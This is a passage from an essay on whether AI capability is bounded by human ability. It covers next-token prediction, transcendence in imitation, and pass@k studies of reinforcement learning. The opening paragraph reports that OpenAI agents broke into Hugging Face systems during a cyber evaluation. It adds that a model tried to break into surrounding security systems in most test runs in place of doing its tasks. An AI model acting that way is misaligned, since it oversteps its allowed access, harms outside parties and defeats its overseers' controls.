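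Capability thresholds are also a poor guide to what a model will choose to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI afterwards built a test in which a model was given very hard tasks and could try to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra therefore behaved better in this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, even though Astra was the more dangerous model by the capability threshold.

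OpenAI has since put more weight on how its models behave. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was revising its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described reviewing safety at each stage of development and demanding stronger evidence that models behave as intended. The company was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

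### What the old phrase is still good for

Some people accept most of this argument but would still keep "human level" as shorthand. The public has heard the phrase for years and roughly understands it, but few voters or ministers could say what a functional zero-day exploit is. Precise thresholds could come later, when discussion turns to particular laws and safeguards.

A vague line can also be useful. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes an article by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They accept that any exact threshold for general intelligence would be arbitrary, but think people can still recognise clear cases. However, they also argue that current systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. If they are right, the shorthand is of little use for warning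 the public about something still to come.

A drawback of specific thresholds is that companies write and rewrite them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and Google DeepMind has published four since May 2024. Some changes reduce what a company must do for a given model. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously, at the level it had first considered, didn't need the stronger safeguards it had planned. That decision may have been correct, since early guesses about danger are often wrong, but such changes make thresholds harder for outsiders to follow than "human level," a phrase no company controls.

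Comparison with humans has also returned in a much broader form. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people". As the Ukrainian news site RBC-Ukraine reported in *OpenAI Is Ready to Give Up Superintelligence If Humanity Cannot Control It* (2026), OpenAI wants AI developers to agree on such limits and raise them as safety measures improve and people become more capable. It also proposes capability thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards for each one. The proposal reflects a worry about control, since people may struggle to understand systems much smarter than they are, even if no single ability looks dangerous.

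Such a limit needs a measure of how smart a model is. RBC-Ukraine reports that OpenAI regards perplexity as the closest thing to an IQ score for models and would combine it with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better, and it comes directly from the average pretraining loss $L$:

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{L}.$$

In the earlier example of the primes below 20, the model that copied people's error rate would have a perplexity of 1.8, and the much more accurate model would have one of 4.0. The example is extreme, but because lower perplexity is better, the worse problem-solver looks smarter on this measure. OpenAI would need to use its other tests to catch the mistake.

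## Does learning from human text limit a model to human ability?

People on both sides of the argument about human level usually assume that a model which learns only from human text can't outdo the people who wrote it. Those who expect progress to slow near human level think this limit still matters, while those who point to reinforcement learning think developers have escaped it. If the assumption is wrong, the limit may never have existed. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues against this assumption, which is still common, and its author admits to having been confused about it for a long time.

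### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) used an example about prime numbers to dispute the idea that learning from human text limits a model to human ability. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer only has to pick two primes and multiply them, but the model reads from left to right, so it has to predict the factors from the product. If it guesses blindly among the 25 primes below 100, its average loss on the first factor is $\ln 25$, about 3.2. If it can factor the product, and the list gives each pair in random order, the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Training therefore rewards the model for learning to factor, which the writer never needed to do.

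Yudkowsky didn't expect any model to manage this with very large primes. He used the example to show that predicting text may take more intelligence than writing it, and he thought much ordinary writing was similar. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the scientists may not have been able to predict, and a news story may describe events that nobody expected. People also spend hours or days on text that a model has to predict with a fixed number of computing steps per token.

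*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* (If Anyone Builds It), a page that accompanies a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a historical version of the argument. The astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the position of Mars night after night but never found the laws behind its motion. A model that had to predict each entry in his journal would do better if it worked out those laws, because it would then know when Mars would appear to move backwards across the sky. This shows only what is possible in principle. The same page notes that language models trained on orbits by researchers failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

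A model may be able to work out a better answer than the one it writes. This could explain why all this seems to conflict with the earlier example of the primes below 20, where a model that copied people's 30% error rate had a lower loss than a more accurate one. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess and act out that person's mistakes without being equally prone to them. A model might likewise work out that the answer is 77, but predict 78 because it infers that the writer of a forum post counts 1 as a prime. Its output would look no better than the writer's, and someone would still have to find a way to get the better answer out of it.

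In the 2023 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever suggested to Dwarkesh Patel that a model trained to predict text could surpass human performance. A user could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. To predict text well, the model would have had to learn how people's thoughts and characteristics lead to what they do, so it could extrapolate from ordinary people to someone much more able. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

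Sutskever offered this as an argument and cited no experiment. In the same interview, he said that AGI would quite likely need something other than the methods of the time. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he later described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected another age of research to follow. So he probably didn't mean that bigger predictors would be enough.

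### What a limited model actually learns

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that predicting text doesn't cap a model at human intelligence, but he objected to Yudkowsky's reasoning. He argued that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is weak evidence of what a system with limited resources will learn from trying.

People are his main example. Astral Codex Ten summarises a theory in neuroscience that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. Perfect prediction would be as hard for a brain as for a language model. A physicist at the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, is in effect trying to predict how a complicated set of detectors will respond to a vast number of particle collisions. Yet nobody concludes from this that human intelligence has no limits. People also can't predict lottery numbers,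 even though they would benefit from doing so and some try.

Kulveit also doubted that a model would learn to predict mistakes in the way Yudkowsky described. Predicting random slips would take an absurd amount of effort, and the easiest way to predict systematic mistakes is often to reproduce the reasoning that caused them. A model might predict 78 because it has learned to count 1 as a prime in certain contexts, without also working out that the correct answer is 77.

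Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he didn't need a claim about perfect prediction. He could refute the idea of a cap by showing only that training still rewards improvement once a model reaches human ability. That seems right, and Kulveit didn't dispute it, but rewarding improvement doesn't guarantee that the model will improve.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, illustrated the gap with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in a sense much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. If a program trains on this game and still wins only a third of the time, as it would without the encrypted message, we learn nothing interesting about the program from the game's theoretical difficulty.

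A model seems more likely to surpass the people who wrote its training text when small improvements in understanding bring small improvements in prediction. For example, a rough idea of how planets move helps a model predict the entries in Tycho Brahe's journal of planetary observations, and a better idea helps it more. Factoring the product of two large primes probably doesn't work this way. A program that is halfway to a working method scores no better than one that has made no progress, so training has nothing to build on.

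Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking while working out what a person would write, or through the predicted writing itself. To find out how a news story will turn out, we could ask the model directly, or ask it to predict what a person would write while reasoning through the question step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps people take, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people.

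He thought each method had advantages. The direct answer benefits from the model's extensive tacit knowledge about news stories, which people lack. But copying human steps seemed to him the most useful approach for most economically valuable tasks. An extremely good predictor would gain little from human steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before anyone built one. Only experiments could therefore settle how much a given model depends on those steps. A model that depends heavily on them may be faster and more consistent than people without having better ideas.

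Whether learning from human text limits a model to human ability still matters because reinforcement learning starts from a model that has learned from such text. The question is also testable. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's post called it "academic in 2024", since developers were by then adding synthetic data and RLHF.

### Averaging out mistakes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, looked for cases in which a model that only imitates outperforms every source of its training data. They called this transcendence, and began by proving that the simplest kind of imitator can't achieve it. Suppose $k$ people each answer every question equally often, and person $i$ has an average score of $R_i$. A perfect imitator gives each answer as often as the group does, so its expected score is the group's average:

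$$R_{\text{model}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R_i\;\le\;\max_i R_i.$$

An average can't be higher than the best score in it, but this limits the model only if it gives answers with the probabilities it learned. A user can change those probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature $\tau$, an answer that had probability $p$ gets a new probability proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, which amounts to taking a vote among its sources.

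Suppose 40% of the sources answer a question correctly. In one case, the rest are split evenly among six wrong answers, with 10% giving each. In the other, 45% of the sources give the same wrong answer and the remaining 15% are split among three more.

| Temperature | Correct when errors are spread out | Correct when 45% share a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
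| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

A model that gives the most common answer in its training text can be right every time, even if no source is right half the time, as long as the correct answer to each question is more common than any one wrong answer. When a wrong answer is the most common, the same method makes the model wrong every time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They used about a billion human games from the website Lichess to train several small models, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the text of the moves. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The models received only the moves, without the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, on three of its difficulty levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce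 a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500, so the first was far stronger than any player in its training data. At a temperature of 1, the advantage disappeared, as the proof predicts.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the weaker model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the way weak players lose. They often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and because different players blunder in different ways, the blunders cancel out.

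The model capped at 1,500 did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues suspected this was because stronger players' moves were too alike. In positions common enough to compare, moves did become less varied as the cap rose from 1,000 to 1,500. They suggested that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1,500-rated player and a 2,000-rated one. The 2,000-rated player may have knowledge that the 1,500-rated player lacks, and voting can't supply it.

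A rating of 1,500 is also modest. Stockfish's lowest level, rated about 1,550, was still favoured to beat the weaker model. Zhang and colleagues stressed that they had shown only that a model could remove errors, and had no evidence that it could find solutions that a human expert could not. Their experiment also does not test Sutskever's proposal, which would require giving a model the players' ratings during training, then asking it to play like someone rated above all of them.

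### Pooling what specialists know

Voting can't correct a misconception that the voters share, and Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that non-experts often do share misconceptions. They describe three ways an imitator might outperform its sources, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. To test these, they invented many facts about fictional people and places, gave each of several simulated experts some of the facts, and trained language models on the text the experts produced.

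Denoising is the voting effect from the chess experiment. When 100 experts each had 20% of the facts right but made different mistakes, a model that learned from all of them answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

Skill selection relies on people writing more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, so that each averages 60% across both. If each writes 80% of the text in their own field, a perfect imitator's accuracy in either field is

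$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.3=0.78.$$

At a temperature of 1, the model scores 78%, while each expert averages 60%. The earlier proof doesn't apply because it assumed that everyone answers every question equally often. Selection can also overcome a shared misconception, as long as the people who hold it rarely answer the question. In the experiment, models became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept closely to their subjects.

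This is probably the main reason chatbots know more than any one person, but it depends on how people behave online. The condition may fail on subjects where most people have an opinion but few have studied the evidence.

The third route, skill generalization, concerns questions that no single source can answer. One expert might know which town a composer came from and another which river runs through that town, but neither could name the river on their own. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts and 80,000 combinations of facts, each within one expert's knowledge. On combinations that needed knowledge from more than one expert, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways raised its score to 37%.

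When the model could write out the intermediate step, such as the name of the town, its accuracy rose above 60%. This is another example of skill selection, because naming the town splits the problem into two questions that someone in the training data could answer. The improvement also suggests why copying human steps, as Christiano described, can be so useful.

This route works, but not well, at least in small models with artificial facts. Combining what people know could still matter a great deal if it improves with scale, because no scientist has read more than a tiny part of the literature. Abreu and colleagues say their account leaves out "skill discovery", which means acquiring an ability that isn't present in the sources at all. Removing errors, choosing the right expert and connecting known facts all start from what people have already written down.

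### Copying someone who is still learning

People discovered everything worth knowing in the training data, and they did it by learning. If a model could imitate how people learn, and not only what they wrote, being limited to human ability would hardly constrain it, because it could continue from where people stopped.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a model can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. He has in mind learning like that of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which permanently adjusts its own parameters as it plays and keeps getting better the longer it runs. A network can easily learn to predict the moves AlphaZero makes at one stage of training, but copying the process by which AlphaZero improves is much harder.

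Byrnes proposed training AlphaZero at chess until it reaches a rating of 2,500, about grandmaster level, then training an ordinary language-model network on the record of that improvement, starting with the first random games. The test is whether, after freezing its parameters, the network can continue the improvement by itself to 3,500, far beyond any human. Byrnes feels very strongly that it can't. The frozen network would have to reproduce, within its temporary working memory, what AlphaZero achieved by changing millions of parameters over millions of games.

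He makes the same prediction about people's learning. In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines removing all linear algebra from a model's training data and then giving it textbooks on the subject to read. He expects it to fail at any problem that goes beyond the textbooks. Each concept makes sense only to someone who already understands several others. A student absorbs them over weeks as her brain changes, but a model with fixed parameters starts over each time it produces a token.

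Others in the discussion objected that the model can write notes for itself, in whatever form helps it most, and build on them. Byrnes answered that the model couldn't understand its notes any more than it could understand a textbook. Another objection was that the weakness he had found comes from the Transformer design, which can do only a limited number of computation steps in a row, rather than from imitation, so a different design might not have it. As far as Byrnes knew, nobody had tried the linear-algebra experiment.

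Some evidence comes from much simpler tasks. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin et al., 2022) trained a Transformer to predict the actions of a reinforcement-learning program over its whole training history. The program improves over that history, so the Transformer can predict its actions accurately only if it learns how the program improves. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (Ma, Zheng and Xiao, 2026) added a compressed long-term memory to this method. In one test, an agent had to find a hidden goal on a nine-by-nine grid while seeing only its own coordinates. The agent learned to find goals in positions it had never met in training, without any change to its parameters.

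Byrnes thinks such results are misleading. If you watch a friend take an hour to find a video-game monster's weak point and then beat the monster in five minutes, you have learned how to beat the monster but not how to learn. He wants researchers to end the training record before the original program has finished improving, then check whether the imitator goes on to do better than anything it saw. Testing new goals on the same kind of grid doesn't show whether it can.

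The analysis by Ma and colleagues gives him some support. They show that an ideal imitator chooses an action $a$, given its history $x$, with probability

$$\pi^*(a\mid x)=\sum_M P(M\mid x)\,P_\phi(a\mid x,M),$$

where $M$ is a possible task and $\phi$ is the program that it copied. In other words, it works out which of the tasks it knows about it is probably facing, then does what the original program would have done. Even a perfect copy improves only as the original does, and on a harder version of the grid the copy suffered from having a poor original.

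*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that the method may also require records of thousands of separate training runs, and that the ability to adapt can fade as training continues. Nobody has comparable records of people learning, since most of what changes in a person's mind over months of study is never written down.

None of this proves that imitation can't reproduce open-ended learning, and slot-machine games and small grids are very different from scientific research. But the burden of proof seems to lie with those who think it can. Byrnes warns against concluding that language models can't reach superintelligence. A developer could add a method that keeps changing the model's parameters, and the model would then be learning from something other than imitation.

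### The limit that survives

Imitation doesn't limit a model to the ability of any one person it learned from, as the chess models and the arithmetic of voting and selection show. It is much less clear whether a model can go beyond the combined knowledge of its sources. Yudkowsky's argument shows that training would reward doing so, and Sutskever's suggests how a user might elicit this ability, but the experiments on imitation provide little evidence that models have it.

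*If Anyone Builds It* mentions signs that recent frontier models do new mathematical work. But the results of such models don't show what imitation alone can do, because developers now typically train them with outcome-based rewards as well.

Learning from human text therefore still limits what a model can discover, but how that limit compares with human ability depends on the task. An imitator can have much broader knowledge than any individual. It can be somewhat better than the best of a group of competent people when their mistakes are scattered, but it will probably share a mistake that nearly everyone makes. It may get about as far on an unsolved problem as the whole field has, which is a much higher standard than the average researcher's but still a human one.

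The soft-cap argument is still partly plausible, since finding what nobody has written down may well be harder than absorbing what somebody has. But the cap would lie around what people know collectively. The case for reinforcement learning also becomes narrower. In the example where 45% of sources share a wrong answer, a verifier would correct the mistake that voting makes worse. This is easy because 40% of the sources already had the correct answer, so the model often produces it. When no source has the answer, the model may never produce a correct one for the verifier to reward.

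## Does reinforcement learning create abilities the model lacked?

A verifier can only reward a correct answer that the model has already produced. Outcome-based reinforcement learning may therefore only make a base model's occasional successes more frequent. In that case, the finished model's abilities still come from human text, and arguments that tie AI progress to human data still hold. That tie is weaker if training also leads to solutions the base model would never have written. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics fit both accounts, because single-attempt scores rise whether a model gains a new ability or uses an old one more reliably.

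### Counting successes over many attempts

Researchers try to tell the two apart by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time. It will almost certainly fail on a single attempt, but it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning can raise the success rate, though slowly at first, because only about 15% of 16-attempt batches contain a success. R1-Zero's training formula gives rare successes extra weight, so after enough batches the model might solve the problem 90% of the time. Most people would say that training had made an existing ability reliable.

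If the model never solves the problem, it learns nothing, because that formula only compares attempts with each other. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from the problems for which it most needs new ideas.

If a trained model solves problems that its base model can't solve in hundreds of attempts, as measured by pass@k, training has probably added an ability.

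### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a wide range of models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 7 to 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with versions that other teams had trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning. The models attempted each problem in six benchmarks up to 1,024 times.

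The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved a share of the problems about nine percentage points higher than its trained version did when each had 128 attempts. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23.

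Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures. Among about 50 programming problems whose results they listed individually, the trained model could no longer solve four that its starting model could, but it could solve one that the starting model couldn't.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and tested it at several points on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on.

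| Training steps | Correct on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit of what current reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation didn't have this limit. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts. But the same question applies to R1, which got its ability partly from reinforcement learning on a much larger base model.

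Some of the evidence for the conclusion is mixed. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same 821 problems. With 256 attempts per problem, models trained with three of them matched or slightly outperformed the base model. To show that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions, they measured the probability that the base model would generate them, but for only two problems. They also left open whether much more reinforcement learning would eventually make a model surpass its base model.

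Two later papers support the view that training mostly makes existing abilities reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but these were easy cases, since an average of 23.5% of its attempts were already correct. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent arithmetic errors internally and concluded that training changes what a model outputs but leaves those representations largely unchanged.

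### Lucky guesses

Guessing also works better with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme case. A base model got every problem in a set of probability questions right at least once in 8,192 attempts, but the answers took only 30 different values, so random guessing would almost certainly have done the same.

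Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one benchmark of grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model for 23. On the AIME, the base model still overtook the trained one after they removed 12 problems that a model could sometimes guess without any reasoning. Programs are also very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Guessing therefore inflates pass@k on some tests, but it doesn't account for the main result.

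Dragoi and colleagues prefer to count the problems a model solves with some minimum reliability. They tested models on five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. The base model solved 15% of these problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1% in at least four-fifths. Training with the algorithm behind R1-Zero raised those figures to 23% and 12%. By this measure, reinforcement learning greatly expanded what the model could do.

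Which measure matters depends on whether the user can check the answers. A mathematician with a proof checker can discard 255 bad proofs and keep the good one, so a rare success is as useful as a reliable one, except that it takes more attempts. A doctor who gets 256 different diagnoses, one of them correct, is no better off without a way to tell which one it is. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that a model that loses its rare successes becomes less useful for searching through many possible solutions, even when its single answers improve.

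### Evidence that training adds something

A model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it can solve falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Early in ordinary training, the model became able to solve some of them, but over the same period it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. A few of the gains may be luck, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt still has about an 8% chance of failing all 256.

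Chen and colleagues blame the losses on training too long on problems the model can already solve. Training typically uses about eight attempts per problem. One success in eight suggests that the model would almost certainly solve the problem in 256 attempts, so further practice on it can't improve pass@256, but does narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, the average score on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

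Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. R1-Zero's method compares each answer with the group's average, so the model would have learned nothing from these problems. They instead gave every wrong answer a fixed penalty, which shifted probability from those answers to others. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks. With a refined version of the method, it went from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, or three more problems out of 30. The tradeoff was a smaller improvement in single-attempt accuracy on most of the benchmarks.

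Other researchers think the negative results come from stopping too early. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that training has two stages, and that both sides of the dispute are right about one of them. In its simplest form, their analysis says that the average push towards a choice $v$ is

$$\eta\,\pi(v)\,A(v),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\pi(v)$ is how often the model makes that choice and $A(v)$ is how much better than average its results are.

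Suppose a model usually starts a certain kind of problem with one of two methods. It picks the decent method 50% of the time, and that method gives a correct answer in 60% of cases. The poor method works in 10% of cases. A third, excellent method works in 95% of cases, but the model tries it only once in a thousand attempts. At first, training reinforces the decent method about 200 times as strongly as the excellent one, because the model uses it so much more often. Once the model picks the decent method 99.8% of the time, that method's success rate is barely above the model's average. If the model still tries the excellent method once in a thousand attempts, training now reinforces the excellent method more strongly.

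The model might stop trying the excellent method before then. Each update that makes the decent method more likely makes the alternatives less likely, and a method the model no longer tries can't earn rewards. Longer training could therefore expand a model's abilities or shrink them, depending on which methods the model still tries when the second stage begins.

The experiments are similarly mixed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* describes restarting training after progress had apparently stopped, with another 2,000 steps raising accuracy from 30% to 41%. In the same experiments, formatting changed early in training while reasoning improved more slowly, so a short run may mostly teach a model how to present its answers. But in both Yue's and Chen's experiments, longer training lowered pass@256, so more steps alone are not enough.

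A model might also gain an ability by becoming more reliable at the steps that ability requires. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that errors compound across steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a five-step problem with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 70%, the probability rises to $0.7^5$, or about 17%.

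To test this, they invented four systems of rules for combining symbols, so that the problems could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. One system represented the settings of a simplified Enigma machine, and another the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. Of the problems that the starting models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models could solve 22.6% at least one time in eight. On those problems, they succeeded about 60% of the time on average.

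Wang and colleagues call this a new capability. Yue and colleagues might not, because a success rate of 0.2% isn't zero. The starting model in the five-step example would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. But what to call it matters less as chains get longer. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of finishing a 50-step argument from 0.5% to 61%. A model could therefore complete arguments that no person has completed, even if people already knew how to take every step.

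Here too, the Llama and Gemma models made gains but became noticeably worse at some operations they had already mastered, apparently because training rewards a higher average even if particular skills get worse.

Cai and colleagues got the largest improvement by combining reinforcement learning with worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it the teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models had failed to solve 538 problems in 256 attempts. After the three rounds, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had previously solved.

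A few worked solutions, then, can give reinforcement learning something to build on. But the teacher supplied the missing idea, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find it alone. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. A model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 got none of the 2024 AIME problems right on a single attempt, perhaps because limits on answer length or format held it back. And ordinary reinforcement learning was not always worse than the method with the teacher. It raised one Qwen model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12% to 37%, a slightly larger gain.

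Together, the experiments count against the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond what its base model could do in a few hundred attempts. They also suggest that the standard recipe mostly makes existing abilities reliable and often loses some rare ones. It is unclear whether this holds for much larger models. *LUMOS* (2026) found that reinforcement learning seemed to build real reasoning ability in smaller models, but at 32 billion parameters its remaining advantage looked more like finding existing solutions faster. However, the larger model already got about 88% of the grade-school test problems right, which left little room to show new abilities.

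### Mathematics at the frontier in 2026

Frontier models have meanwhile gone far beyond anything in these experiments. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two sets differ, but corrections alone couldn't explain such a large difference in scores.

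Like the AIME, FrontierMath has known answers, so it can't show whether a model goes beyond what people have discovered. Unsolved problems, such as those left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, are a better test because nobody could have trained a model on a solution that didn't exist. But mathematicians checking a claimed solution have to search the literature as well as read the proof, because the model may have found the solution in a forgotten paper.

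In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker rejects any invalid step. Passing this check is strong evidence that a proof is correct, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). For those results, readers have to rely on OpenAI and on the mathematicians who examine them.

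If even a modest share of these results is both correct and new, AI in mathematics is not limited to what people have written down. That would fit Barnett's expectation that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems. It wouldn't meet his test, which requires a high success rate on arbitrary statements, because a collection of successes doesn't show how often the model failed.

We can't tell from this how much reinforcement learning contributed. Developers of frontier models combine it with larger base models, synthetic data, distillation and more computing power for each answer, and any of these could account for part of the improvement. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a developer would have to give the same problems to the base model and the trained one, with the same tools and the same total computing power. Outsiders can't do this because they don't have the base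 models.

Even that experiment might not settle the matter for research-level proofs. If a base model would write a particular proof once in a billion attempts, a million attempts would have only a 0.1% chance of including it. One could still insist that the base model "already had" the ability, but nobody could test the claim or use the ability. The model would still have started from human text, but that would no longer tell us much about where to expect progress to stop.

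### Skills trained one at a time

Even if reinforcement learning creates new abilities, training models on specific tasks in advance may be the wrong way to do it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) finds it odd that some people expect human-level AI soon and are also enthusiastic about the current growth of reinforcement learning. AI companies pay for collections of exercises that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argues that these exercises are pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

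Patel illustrates this with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the same biologist has a hundred other small tasks that change from day to day. Nobody would build a training process for each of them. People are valuable because they can pick up such tasks from a few comments and some experience.

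Patel considers two replies. The first is that companies only need to train an AI researcher, which could then work out how to make machines learn as people do. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He also notes that nobody would need to teach models to make PowerPoint slides if automated researchers were about to make such training unnecessary. The second reply is that training a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and other standard tools, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

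A reader gives a better answer in a comment under the essay. The reader accepts that a single model may need perhaps a thousand times as much data as a person to learn a skill, but suggests that a large group of models might still learn a new job faster than a person could. Tens of thousands of copies could work in different companies, identify the skills they lacked, build exercises for those skills and train the next version on them. The reader also suggests that models might learn to handle unfamiliar situations in general by training on varied enough exercises, much as pretraining on varied text gave them common sense.

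The commenter also doesn't think AI researchers would need a sudden insight into how people learn. If that problem would take human researchers another 5 to 15 years, AI that wrote all the code and helped interpret experiments might shorten that to one to three years.

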